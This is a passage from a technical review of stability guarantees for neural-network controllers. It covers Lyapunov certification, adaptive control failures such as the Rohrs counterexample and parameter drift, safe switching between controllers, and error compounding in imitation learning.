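In the hand calculation, splitting never finishes at the operating point, because the bound on any range from 0 to a is −0.49a², which is negative however small a is. Real verifiers have a similar problem because the decrease in V shrinks to zero at the operating point, so most of them leave out a small zone around it. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) leave out a radius of one millionth, and they put the radius for competing tools at between 0.0001 and about 0.1.

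A proof can miss an oscillation inside the excluded zone. In the previous section's limit cycle, x alternated between about −0.067 and 0.067. Since x² decreases everywhere outside that cycle, a check that skipped |x| < 0.1 would pass this loop. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore say that their proofs do not establish asymptotic stability. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) gets a somewhat stronger result by excluding not a box but a set where V is below a small threshold. If V decreases in the band just outside this set, runs that enter the set stay there.

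Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, exclude nothing from verification. A language model proposes a formula for the Lyapunov function V, and either an automatic solver or Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, must verify every condition. They verified 81 of 105 test problems, but the controllers were short formulas rather than networks.

### Networks that settle by construction

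Designers can also restrict a network so that the loop settles whatever its weights are. In the θ example, let the learned component subtract

w = (0.5 + 0.9 tanh N(x)) x,

where N is any network. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, w stays between −0.4x and 1.4x, and each deviation is at most 0.9 times the one before. Even a badly trained N can't stop the loop from settling, though it can make it slow. The catch is that the designer needs the sector, and therefore a V, before training starts.

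For plants with several state variables, designers more often build in only part of the proof. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use V = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where G is a network that changes every distance by a factor between μ and ν. It follows that

(μ²/2)‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ (ν²/2)‖x‖²,

so V is positive away from the operating point by construction, and only its decrease needs checking. For a pendulum, the average certified area within the training box was 132, compared with 60 for a plain quadratic V. For a vehicle on a circular path, the plain quadratic did better once they extended the check beyond the training box, with an average of 56 to the network's 24. A neural V is therefore not always worth the trouble.

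Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, limit how steep their networks can be to make the check faster. No hidden layer can enlarge the difference between two inputs, so they can set the Lipschitz constant of the whole network in advance. They use this constant to derive limits on the second and third derivatives of V. These limits restrict how far V can bend between the centre of a box and its edge, which tightens the bounds and reduces the number of splits.

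### What has been certified so far

Other groups have made the check faster by changing the training. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024, final version 2026), Shi, Li and colleagues include the verifier's bounds in the training score. They also give the verifier the boxes that training has already split. On their largest problem, this cut the checking time from more than 12 hours to 48 minutes.

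The table lists some of the results, all for simulated plants. Each percentage is the share of the studied box of states that was certified. The percentages for Shi and colleagues were calculated from the volumes they report.

| Work | Plant | State variables | Certified | Time for the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | pendulum | 2 | 72% | 0.7 s |
| Shi and colleagues | pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 88% | 1.8 s |
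| Wei and colleagues | pole on a cart | 4 | 5.4% | 13 s |
| Shi and colleagues | pole on a cart | 4 | 8.4% | 2.7 s |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | two-joint arm | 4 | V decreases throughout the box | 2.4 min |
| Wei and colleagues | drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | settling to a small ball | 8.4 min |
| Shi and colleagues | drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | 1.0% | 49 s |
| Shi and colleagues | the same drone, controlled from sensor readings | 8 | 0.1% | 48 min |
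| Wei and colleagues | robot arm with four joints | 8 | settling to a small ball | 9.5 h |

The falling percentages partly reflect geometry. A ball that touches every side of its box fills 79% of the box in two dimensions but only 1.6% in eight. The boxes also differ between plants and papers, so the percentages can't be used to rank the results. A better comparison is with a conventional controller on the same plant. For the pole on a cart, Wei and colleagues certified 5.4% of the box with their networks and 0.19% with a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard design.

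These networks are tiny by modern AI standards. For the drone and the robot arm, Wei and colleagues used 128 hidden neurons for V and 32 for the controller. Yarbrough and colleagues certified a larger controller, with four layers of 64 neurons, on the two-joint arm. They also certified an epidemic model with ten state variables, but it had no neural controller. They prove that checking a V of their type is co-NP-complete. As with the single-neuron problem in the previous section, better software is therefore unlikely to remove the size limit altogether.

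One way to handle more than eight state variables is to prove a different property, contraction, which means that any two runs of the loop move closer together by a suitable measure of distance. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) do this for a drone with ten state variables in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*. Checking their condition directly would involve 2¹⁰⁰ cases, but a theorem about matrices reduces these to 1,024, and training took less than ten minutes. However, the guarantee holds only while runs stay in the certified region, which their definition does not require.

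The other way is to accept weaker evidence. For a drone with twelve state variables, *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* reports more than a million simulated runs, all of which settled. With 95% confidence, that puts the failure rate below about 3 in a million for starting states drawn the same way. But a targeted search often found states where the candidate Lyapunov function V rose, so V was not a valid Lyapunov function.

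Published proofs can also contain mistakes. The same paper points out that in two earlier methods, the network's command at the supposed operating point would not hold the plant there, so the plant could not settle at that point, contrary to the proofs. A check that leaves out the operating point cannot catch this error. Shi and colleagues mention an earlier result for a simulated aircraft with six state variables that depended on an implementation error. The training no longer worked once other researchers had corrected that error.

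### What the guarantee covers

A correct proof applies only to the model, the stated region and the assumed disturbances, and a real plant can depart from all three. Ledesma Martin and Pauli model their pendulum in steps of 0.05 seconds and hold its speed constant within each step. At 12 radians per second, the edge of their training box, the pendulum turns 34 degrees in one step, so the model is crude there. In a benchmark from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a small network trained to approximate a drone's dynamics replaces the equations, so a successful check proves only that the controller stabilises the approximation.

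The usual reply is that a proof can allow for such errors. Li and colleagues give a condition for a disturbance d that can take any value within known limits:

V(x(k+1)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x(k)) + ψ(d),

where κ is the fraction of V that the loop removes at each step and ψ(d) is the most that the disturbance can add. If ψ(d) never exceeds κρ, a run that starts with V below ρ stays there. As with input-to-state stability, the disturbance can include model error as long as someone can bound it.

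In the θ example, suppose the plant multiplies the deviation by 1.2 at each step, but engineers know this number only to within 0.1. The safe range of θ shrinks a little, from between −0.5 and 1.5 to between −0.4 and 1.4. Guaranteed performance also gets worse. With an exact model, θ = 0.5 removes a deviation in one step, but now the best guarantee any fixed θ can give is that at most a tenth remains. The region of attraction shrinks most. With commands limited to 1, the proof has to assume a factor of 1.3, so it covers deviations below 3.3 instead of 5. The 8% uncertainty removes a third of the certified region, even if the true factor is 1.2 and the whole original region is safe.

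Better training can more than make up for this loss. Wei and colleagues' proofs allow for disturbances, yet for the pendulum they cover 72% of the box, compared with 29% for an earlier neural method that assumed an exact model. With the networks, the drone settled in 2.0 seconds and the robot arm in 5.6, compared with 4.8 and 5.3 seconds with the linear-quadratic regulator. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) makes certified performance under uncertainty a training goal, but leaves integral quadratic constraints to future work.

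The disturbances these proofs allow for are often very small, however. The robot arm's certificate allows for a vertical force of up to 0.025 newtons at the arm's tip, about the weight of 2.5 grams, so the guarantee would no longer apply if the arm picked up a pencil. The drone's certificate allows for a sideways push of 0.006 newtons on a 2 kg machine, far less than a light breeze would exert. Both loops may well tolerate more, but showing that takes a new proof with a larger bound, a test on hardware, or a filter that checks commands while the loop runs.

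## Theory: components that keep learning while the loop runs

The proofs in the previous section hold only for fixed weights. Control theorists have long studied online adaptation, which they call adaptive control, mostly with a few adjustable gains instead of a whole network. Their results apply fairly directly to networks, including the results on how learning can destabilise a loop.

### Model reference adaptive control

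In model reference adaptive control (MRAC), the designer chooses a reference model, a simulated system that responds to the target the way the plant should. The error e is the plant's output y minus the reference model's output y_m. A rule adjusts the controller's gains in the direction that should shrink e.

Take a plant whose output follows dy/dt = −y + 2u, where the designer does not know the numbers −1 and 2. The reference model is dy_m/dt = −3y_m + 3r, with r the target, and the controller is u = k_y y + k_r r. With k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5 the plant would behave exactly like the reference model. The controller starts from other values and changes them by

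dk_y/dt = −y e,

dk_r/dt = −r e.

If the output is positive and too high, k_y falls, which lowers the command.

A Lyapunov function shows that this works. Let a and b be the distances of k_y and k_r from their ideal values. Then de/dt = −3e + 2(ay + br), and for V = e²/2 + a² + b² the terms containing a and b cancel, which leaves

dV/dt = −3e².

V never increases, and the error goes to zero if the target is bounded. But a and b no longer appear in the result, so the proof does not guarantee that the gains reach their ideal values.

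In the late 1970s several groups proved results of this kind for wide classes of plants. The proofs mattered because adaptive controllers had a poor reputation after one contributed to the crash of an X-15 rocket plane. The proofs assumed that the designer knew an upper limit on the number of the plant's poles and the plant's exact relative degree, which is the number of times one has to differentiate the output before the command appears. With that knowledge, the designer could keep the error from lagging the gain corrections by more than 90 degrees at any frequency. Nobody can have that knowledge of a real plant, because real plants have unmodelled dynamics that add lag at high frequencies.

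### The Rohrs counterexample

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, examined what happens when the assumption fails. Their plant was

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229),

where s stands for differentiation. The first factor is the plant from the example above. The second responds about 15 times faster and is well damped, so a designer could reasonably leave it out. They treated the plant as first order, used the reference model 3/(s + 3), and started from k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14. A disturbance, where there was one, added to the measured output.

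| Target | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | gains climb until the loop fails |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no failure in 20 seconds |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | oscillation grows until the loop fails |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | output seems settled, then the loop fails after about nine minutes |
| 0 | constant 3 | output seems settled for a long time, then the loop fails |

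If the plant were first order, every fixed k_y below 0.5 would give a stable loop, however strong the feedback. With the extra factor, the loop becomes unstable when k_y falls below about −17, and at that limit it oscillates at 16.1 radians per second.

The failure at 16.1 rad/s is caused by the plant's phase lag. The adjustment rule multiplies the output by the error and integrates the product. Suppose the output contains c sin ωt and the error is a sin(ωt + φ). Their product averages (ac/2) cos φ, so its integral keeps growing for as long as the oscillation lasts, and so does the correction it produces. In small-gain terms, the learning path has infinite gain. The proofs held despite this because the correction always opposed the error. At 16.1 rad/s the plant delays the correction by half a cycle, so it adds to the error. In the simulation the oscillation and the gains grew together, and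 the loop diverged while the gains were still well inside the range where the linearised loop is stable.

At 8 rad/s the lag at the starting gains is only 133 degrees. With k_y = −5.1 and k_r = 1.3, the full plant also reproduces the reference model's response at that frequency exactly, and the loop is stable. As the target's frequency approaches 16.1 rad/s, the gains that would remove the error completely approach k_y = −17 and k_r = 0, where the loop is on the edge of instability.

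### Drift behind a settled output

The failures with a constant target and a slow disturbance are more worrying because the output shows so little sign of them beforehand. With a target of 2, the output stays at 2 whenever k_y + k_r = 0.5. The pairs (−1, 1.5) and (−10, 10.5) both satisfy this, so a steady error of zero is consistent with either.

Suppose a disturbance leaves an oscillation of amplitude A in the output. The oscillation appears in both y and e, so their product contains A² sin² ωt, which is never negative and on average pushes k_y down. The output then begins to fall below the target, and the rule raises k_r to compensate. In this process, called parameter drift, the two gains move along the line k_y + k_r = 0.5, with k_y falling by A²/4 a second, and nothing pushes them back. The loop fails once k_y passes −17.

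A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. Cutting the disturbance to a tenth would extend the time to failure from nine minutes to more than 15 hours, so a one-hour test would end with a settled output and a tiny error. Feedback that suppresses the disturbance delays failure in the same way. They also tried a plant with less damping, 100/(s² + 8s + 100), and a disturbance of only 0.1 sin 8t. The gains drifted more slowly but didn't have to drift as far before the loop failed, so failure took about as long.

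The 1983 report concluded that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other control methods. In a milder journal version with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) accept the algorithms where engineers can guarantee stability some other way, for example by switching to a known stable backup controller.

### Why settling conflicts with learning

In a commentary printed directly after the journal version, Åström said that the infinite-gain argument missed part of the problem. A constant target can determine only one parameter, but the algorithm was adjusting two, so they could end up anywhere on a curve. A sinusoidal target determines both, because the response has a size and a delay.

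The general condition is persistent excitation. Let φ be the vector of signals that multiply the parameters, here (y, r). The signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a number α > 0 such that

∫ φφᵀ dτ ⪰ αI over every window from t to t + T.

This condition requires the signals in every window to vary enough to tell any two sets of parameters apart. When y and r both stay at 2, every entry of φφᵀ is 4, so the matrix gives zero in the direction (1, −1), which is the direction of the drift. *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (Patil, 2026) shows that the condition amounts to requiring the accumulated prediction error to have a single, well-defined minimum in every window.

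Feedback works against this condition. When the target is constant, a good controller removes the variation in y and leaves hardly anything to learn from. Nguyen's *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited* gives an example in which the loop looks excellent throughout. For a specially constructed disturbance, the deviation shrinks in proportion to (1 + t)^(−5/12). After 5,000 seconds it is at 3% of its starting value, but the adaptive gain has reached about −190 and will keep growing in magnitude without limit.

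One remedy is to add a probing signal to the target, although this deliberately disturbs the plant. Rohrs and colleagues point out that the inputs that destabilised their loop counted as exciting by the usual measure, so the signal must vary at low frequencies, where the model is good, and strongly enough to outweigh variation at other frequencies.

Åström suggests monitoring the excitation and switching off adaptation when the excitation is poor, following the rule "don't fit a model to bad data". The loop then cannot adapt to changes in the plant that happen during those periods.

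A third option, concurrent learning, stores data from an earlier, more varied period and keeps fitting them alongside the new data. Patil shows that this adds a term to dV/dt that makes V fall in every parameter direction if the stored data are varied enough. But if an actuator has worn since the data were recorded, fitting the old data moves the parameters towards values that are no longer right.

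### The remedies and what they give up

Most of the other remedies restrict the learning instead of improving its data. As Nguyen says, they no longer guarantee that the error goes to zero.

A dead zone stops the adaptation while the error is below a threshold. In the drift example, a threshold larger than the remaining oscillation would keep k_y constant. The designer has to know how large the disturbances get, and the loop never learns to correct an error below the threshold. The neural network that NASA flew on an F-15 had dead zones and limits on its weights.

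Leakage pulls every parameter towards zero, as in dk/dt = −ye − σk. If a disturbance pushes a parameter up by 0.1 per second, a leak of σ = 0.01 per second stops it at 10. But the leak also acts when nothing is wrong, so it pulls good gains away from their best values. A variant called e-modification makes the leak proportional to the size of the error, so it fades as the error shrinks. Patil objects that leakage confines the parameters without making the data more informative, and only selects one of the parameter values that fit the data equally well.

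Another variant of leakage makes the loop more robust but less accurate, and Nguyen works out by how much. The faster standard MRAC learns, the less delay it tolerates, and the tolerable delay falls towards zero as the learning rate increases. In one simulation, of a plant that was unstable without control, a delay of 0.002 seconds was enough to destabilise it. With the modified rule the loop could tolerate 0.28 seconds, but its output settled at 1.5 when the reference model was at 1. On the Rohrs plant the same method restores a phase margin of 45 degrees, and Nguyen's formula implies that the output then settles about 10% below a constant target. However, Nguyen chose the strength of the leak using the equation of the unmodelled dynamics, which a designer would not normally have.

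Parameter projection keeps the gains within fixed limits, so they cannot drift indefinitely. The limits have to include good gains and exclude dangerous ones, and choosing them requires some of the knowledge that adaptation was supposed to replace. Keeping k_y above −17 would not be enough for the Rohrs plant, because the failure at 16.1 rad/s began with the gains inside the stable range.

L1 adaptive control separates the speed of learning from the speed of the commands. It estimates the combined effect of everything the model leaves out, as fast as the computer allows, and passes the correction through a low-pass filter. Only slow corrections reach the plant, so the loop does not correct fast errors.

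Critics doubt that the learning in L1 control contributes anything. If they are right, L1 control is safe largely because its learning has no lasting effect. *Adaptation is Unnecessary in L1-"Adaptive" Control* (2014) proves that the controller's output always converges to that of a fixed PI controller, which is a PID controller without the derivative term. According to *When is a Parameterized Controller Suitable for Adaptive Control?* (2014), L1 control with a first-order filter stabilises no more plants than its fixed counterpart, whereas MRAC can stabilise some that no fixed linear controller can. The original paper, *Design and Analysis of a Novel L1 Adaptive Control Architecture*, presents much the same behaviour as an advantage, because the loop responds as a fixed controller would if its designer had known the plant's parameters. It also states that the method reduces to a fixed robust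 design in some cases.

The last remedy is to learn much more slowly than the plant moves. The plant then has time to respond fully to each small change in the gains, and only the average push on the gains matters. Engineers call this time-scale separation. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, turn it into an exact test. For a single adjustable gain and a periodic signal, slow learning is stable if

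Σ Re H(jω_k) |φ_k|² > 0,

and unstable if the sum is negative. Here φ_k is the strength of the signal at frequency ω_k, and H is the response of the error to a gain correction. Its real part is positive where the error lags by less than 90 degrees. So the old assumption need not hold at every frequency, as long as most of the signal's weighted energy lies where it does hold.

For the Rohrs plant, H has a positive real part below about 4 rad/s at the starting gains, and below about 9 rad/s once k_y has reached −5.1. This fits the run at 8 rad/s that did not fail. By the same test, if the signal's energy lies at frequencies where the real part is negative, the gains drift away however slowly they learn. The theorem also assumes that the plant is stable before learning starts, so a slow learner can fine-tune a working loop but cannot be relied on to fix a failing one. Lippi's trials of different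 learning rates, in the section on simulation, test the same idea with a neural network.

### The benchmark in flight

Xargay, Dobrokhodov and colleagues (2010), in *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, ran the Rohrs benchmark in flight. The team included developers of L1 control as well as Valavani from the original study. They used a small unmanned aircraft with its commercial autopilot as the baseline controller and an adaptive layer that adjusted the autopilot's target turn rate. Software added artificial dynamics to the measured turn rate, so that the signal lagged by half a cycle at 1.6 rad/s. The team then commanded a turn rate that oscillated at that frequency around a constant value.

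| Adaptive layer | Parameters | Tracking |
|---|---|---|
| standard MRAC | drifted, with commands beyond 100 degrees per second | lost |
| MRAC with e-modification | bounded | missed even the constant part of the target |
| L1 | bounded | followed the constant part but not the oscillation |

With learning 1.5 times faster, the parameters in standard MRAC drifted slowly at first and then diverged at 110 seconds. They also drifted slowly on the unmodified aircraft, without artificial dynamics. In the last test, the researchers let MRAC go unstable and then switched to L1, which recovered the aircraft in about 1.5 seconds. The L1 filter passed frequencies up to about 0.6 rad/s, so nobody expected L1 to follow an oscillation at 1.6 rad/s. In further flights, L1's tracking gradually worsened as the frequency rose from 0.3 to 1 rad/s.

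These flights are good evidence that L1 control avoids the Rohrs failure on real hardware, because the team had tuned L1 and MRAC to tolerate the same delay in simulation. The critics' objection remains open, since no fixed PI controller flew in place of the adaptive layer. The team did test the autopilot on its own in one simulation, which connected the real flight hardware to a simulated aircraft. With one aileron stuck at −6 degrees, the autopilot recovered in about 20 seconds alone and about 15 with L1, a fairly small benefit. Standard MRAC also took about 20 seconds, but its parameters drifted to instability after the aileron began to work again.

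In the same simulator, standard MRAC produced a burst while the target was oscillating at 1 rad/s. Its commands suddenly swung to 100 degrees per second in both directions. About 20 seconds later, one parameter had jumped to a new value and tracking was good again. A likely explanation is that the parameters had drifted until the loop became unstable, and the violent motion then supplied the information that the steady oscillation had lacked. The team thought they would probably have lost the aircraft without the autopilot's limits on commands.

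### Neural networks that keep learning

A neural network has far more parameters than a controller with two gains, and the data leave more of them undetermined. Patil extends the excitation condition to networks by replacing φ with the sensitivity of the output to each weight. Some changes to the weights don't affect the output for any data, so no probing signal can determine all the weights. For example, if a neuron passes positive inputs through unchanged and blocks negative ones, doubling its input weights and halving its output weights has no effect. This needn't matter for control, but it means that small tracking errors and bounded weights are weak evidence that the network has learned the plant.

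The gap in the MRAC proof also appears with neural networks. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) derives the network version of dV/dt, in which the weight errors again cancel. No network fits the plant perfectly, so a small approximation error takes the place of the disturbance. The weights can then drift indefinitely while the tracking error stays bounded.

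Most recent designs use the remedies from the 1980s or update fewer weights. *VPD-Centric Cascading Control with Neural Network Optimization for Energy-Efficient Climate Management* (2026) uses leakage in a greenhouse controller but gives only an informal proof. *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems* (2025) updates only the output layer in real time, which makes the problem linear in the parameters again. The weights converge only if the stored data are varied enough, so the algorithm selects data that are as varied as possible. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) selects one layer to update when an actuator fails. It proves that the tracking error stays bounded, assuming that an ideal setting of that layer exists, which might not be true after a severe enough fault.

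*Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning* (2026) combines leakage with stored data. The weight error shrinks quickly to a remainder that depends on the leak and the network's approximation error, and more excitation makes the remainder smaller. However, the proof assumes that the plant's state is bounded, so it does not show that the learning network stabilises the loop. The paper gives a stabilising baseline input as the usual way to keep the state bounded.

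### Switching between controllers

Switching between two controllers can destabilise a loop even if each controller stabilises it on its own. So engineers who avoid continuous learning by freezing each network and occasionally replacing it with a better one need more than a stability proof for each version. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, by Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate, starts from this problem.

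A plant with two state variables shows how:

x₁(k+1) = 2x₂(k) + u₁(k)

x₂(k+1) = 2x₁(k) + u₂(k).

Without control, x₁ and x₂ make each other grow. Controller A uses u₂ = −2x₁ to cancel the effect of x₁ on x₂, and controller B uses u₁ = −2x₂ to cancel the effect of x₂ on x₁. Either controller alone is enough to break this feedback loop.

| Step | A only | B only | A and B in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
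| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (8, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 16) |

Each controller needs two steps to bring the state to zero, and the first step can double one of the variables. If the loop switches controllers at every step, the doubling repeats and neither controller reaches its second step. The loop would settle if each controller stayed on for at least two steps, a minimum period that engineers call a dwell time.

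Saccani and colleagues use a condition on the state instead. A new controller with gain γ_M may take over only if

γ_F (γ_M + 1) |x| ≤ r_i,

where γ_F is the gain of the plant together with its baseline controller, |x| is the size of the state at that moment, and r_i is a budget for the i-th update. Suppose γ_F = 2 and the budget is 1. If the state has size 0.1, the new controller's gain can be up to 4. At 0.4 it can be at most 0.25, and above 0.5 no update is possible, so the old controller stays. In the version the team used in its simulations, the squares of all the budgets must add up to a finite number. The total disturbance that switching adds is then finite too, however many updates there are. The new network doesn't have to be optimal, so the training can stop early.

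In 50 simulated runs with two robots crossing a narrow gap, this method cut the average cost by 35% compared with a controller trained once in advance, and by 40% when sudden pushes disturbed the robots. The guarantee holds only if the plant is already stable or has a stabilising baseline controller. It also requires an exact model, because the controller works out the disturbance by comparing the plant's state with the model's prediction. The team leaves model errors to future work.

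Other recent work places conditions on the set of controllers. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) requires that, under each candidate controller, runs from different starting states converge exponentially towards each other, so that the effect of each switch fades and its cost stays bounded. The two controllers in the table meet this requirement, so meeting it is not enough to make rapid switching safe. *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control* (2026) gives a test that identifies a stabilising controller with a chosen probability, without assuming that every candidate works.

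The rule based on the size of the state is the most cautious of these. Awkwardly, it allows large updates when the state is close to the operating point, where the old controller is evidently working adequately, but only a gentle new controller or none at all after a fault has moved the plant far from that point.

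## Theory: environments that change in response to the component

A learned component can fit its training data perfectly and still fail in use, because its own actions then determine what data it receives. Sometimes the problem is already in the training data, which reflects the controller that was running when the data was recorded. A component trained to imitate a skilled operator can also drift into situations the operator never encountered, and people can change their behaviour in response to a prediction.

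### Data recorded under a working controller

Suppose a heater warms a room by 1 degree per unit of power, and the weather adds a disturbance d. Let u be the power and x the temperature, both measured from their usual values, so that x = u + d. A baseline controller applies u = −4x, which gives x = d/5 and u = −4d/5. In the recorded data, x therefore always equals −u/4. A model fitted to predict temperature from power will match every data point, but it will predict that each extra unit of power cools the room by a quarter of a degree. This model is the controller's rule solved for x, and contains nothing about the heater. A new controller designed from it would turn up the heating when the room is warmer than usual.

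Lippi calls this closed-loop identification bias. A longer recording gives the same wrong answer. Adding a random probing signal to the command helps, but the signal has to be large:

| Size of probe relative to disturbance | Learned effect of one unit of power (true value 1) |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.83 |

Instrumental variable methods, which Lippi lists among the remedies, use the probe better. They compare how much the temperature and the power each move with the probe, ignoring all other variation. In this example both move by a fifth of the probe, so with enough data the estimate is 1 for a probe of any size. Another remedy is to accept only models that the known baseline controller would stabilise. The false model fails that test, because with u = −4x it becomes x = x + d, which has no solution unless d is zero.

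Lippi's account leaves out a condition that matters in practice. If a command takes one time step to have an effect, the bias appears only when disturbances persist from one step to the next, as weather does, because a command cannot be correlated with a disturbance that is independent of everything before it.

Deploying a model causes a distribution shift even if the model is unbiased. Lippi shows that the shift stays bounded, and roughly proportional to the parameter error, as long as a stabilising baseline controller remains in the loop. This guarantee doesn't apply to a component that replaces the controller.

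### Copying an expert

In imitation learning, a component learns to reproduce the commands of an expert (a person or an existing controller). The simplest version, behaviour cloning, only trains the component to predict the expert's commands from recorded states.

Suppose the copy picks a wrong command once in 1,000 steps on the expert's states, and the task takes 100 steps. If mistakes did not affect later states, the copy would make 0.1 mistakes per task on average. But a mistake can take the plant to a state the expert never visited, where the copy has no data. If every command after that is wrong, the average rises to about 4.9.

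Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate an earlier bound by Ross and Bagnell for this effect:

J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

Here J is the total cost of a T-step task, with a cost between 0 and 1 per step, and ε is the copy's error rate on the expert's states. Some tasks show this quadratic growth, so the bound can't be improved in general.

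Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The copy controls the plant, the expert states the right command for each state the copy reached, and the new pairs join all the earlier data for the next round of training. After enough rounds, at least one of the copies satisfies

J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant,

where ε is now the error rate of the best possible copy on all the states visited during training. The number u is the most that one wrong command can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, the quadratic bound allows an extra cost of 1,000, which is the maximum anyway. If the expert can recover from any mistake at a cost of 3, the DAgger bound allows 3 plus the constant. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u is as large as T and DAgger's guarantee is no better. It also needs an expert who is available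 throughout training, and a plant that can survive being controlled by a bad copy.

### Continuous commands

Both bounds count commands as right or wrong. That suits a game with a few buttons, but a copied steering angle is never exactly right, so by this count ε is 1 however good the copy is. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can then compound exponentially, even on a plant that settles by itself. They assume the following:

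- The plant is deterministic and smooth, and the learner does not know its equations.
- The expert is deterministic and smooth, and uses only the current state.
- Both the plant alone and the plant under the expert are exponentially stable in a strong sense. The effect of any difference in starting state or command is at most a constant times ρᵗ after t steps, with ρ below 1.
- The learner has n noise-free recordings of H steps, and cannot consult the expert or try anything on the plant.
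- The copy is "simple": its average command is a smooth function of the current state alone, and any randomness it adds is the same in every state.

There are then tasks on which a simple copy can get its error on the expert's states down to a constant times ε_n, a number that shrinks as n grows. Yet for every method that produces simple copies, at least one of these tasks has an error in use of at least

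C · min(1.05ᴴ ε_n, 1/(ML²)),

where C is a constant and L and M limit how steep and how curved the copy may be. The factor 1.05ᴴ is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. It doesn't matter how the method uses the recordings, so the result also covers offline reinforcement learning.

At the centre of the proof is a pair of plants, given here with the paper's parameter μ set to one half:

| | Plant 1 | Plant 2 |
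|---|---|---|
| next x₁ | 1.5x₁ + 0.75x₂ + u₁ | −0.875x₁ + 0.75x₂ + u₁ |
| next x₂ | −0.75x₁ + u₂ | u₂ |
| expert's u₁ | −1.5x₁ − 0.75x₂ | 0.875x₁ − 0.75x₂ |
| expert's u₂ | 0.75x₁ | 0 |

Both plants settle without control. In the relevant recordings x₁ is always zero, so the two experts give identical commands and the recordings can't be used to tell the plants apart. Near zero, a smooth copy of the experts behaves like u₁ = ax₁ − 0.75x₂, where the data do not determine the gain a. Each step then multiplies x₁ by 1.5 + a in plant 1 and by a − 0.875 in plant 2. Plant 1 settles only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5, and plant 2 only if a is between −0.125 and 1.875, so no value of a settles both. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, makes deviations grow by 19% a step in either plant, so an error of 0.001 reaches almost 1 after 40 steps. The initial error arises because the copy can only approximate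 a curved function in another part of the task.

The copy causes the instability. When plant 1 runs without control, x₂ keeps x₁ from growing, and the copied command −0.75x₂ cancels that effect exactly. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a task built this way, ordinary behaviour cloning performed worse in the loop as training went on, even though its error on held-out recordings fell. Random commands performed better than every learned controller they tried.

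This is a worst-case result about tasks built for the purpose and does not show that ordinary tasks are like them. But an engineer with only the recordings could not tell which kind of task produced them.

### What the result leaves open

The argument fails if any one of several assumptions is dropped. If the learner has the plant's equations, it can limit its search to copies that stabilise the plant. Memory can also help. Suppose a plant multiplies its state by either 2 or −2 at each step, and the learner has no information about the sign. Any smooth copy that uses only the current state fails for one of the signs. A controller that alternates between u = −2x and u = 2x brings the state to zero within two steps for either sign, because one of the two commands cancels the plant's motion exactly.

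Robot designers already use a form of memory called action chunking, in which the controller plans several commands from one observation and executes them all before using another. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that, with long enough chunks, the controller's error in use is at most a constant times its error on the expert's states, however long the task. The result requires the plant to be stable on its own, so that errors shrink between observations. In robots, a conventional low-level controller that holds commanded positions often provides this stability. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) analyzes how that controller's fixed gains affect the growth of imitation errors.

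Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested the stability condition on twelve simulated robot tasks by adding a small error to one command and replaying the rest. Based on the fitted trend over 24 steps, the deviation at least halved for fewer than 6% of starting states in every task, and at least doubled for 3% to 31% of them, depending on the task. Over the first 8 steps, it at least doubled for 40% to 85%. So errors typically grow quickly and then level off. This weakens the case for chunking without refuting the theorem, which allows some initial growth. A deviation that shrank by a steady 2% a step would also not halve in 24 steps. Observing the state again at every step didn't solve the problem either, since the learned controllers rarely made the deviation shrink.

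Chunking may also work for other reasons. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared chunking with controllers that choose a new command at every step from an observation several steps old.

| Simulated tasks | Current observation | Chunks | Old observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 manipulation tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
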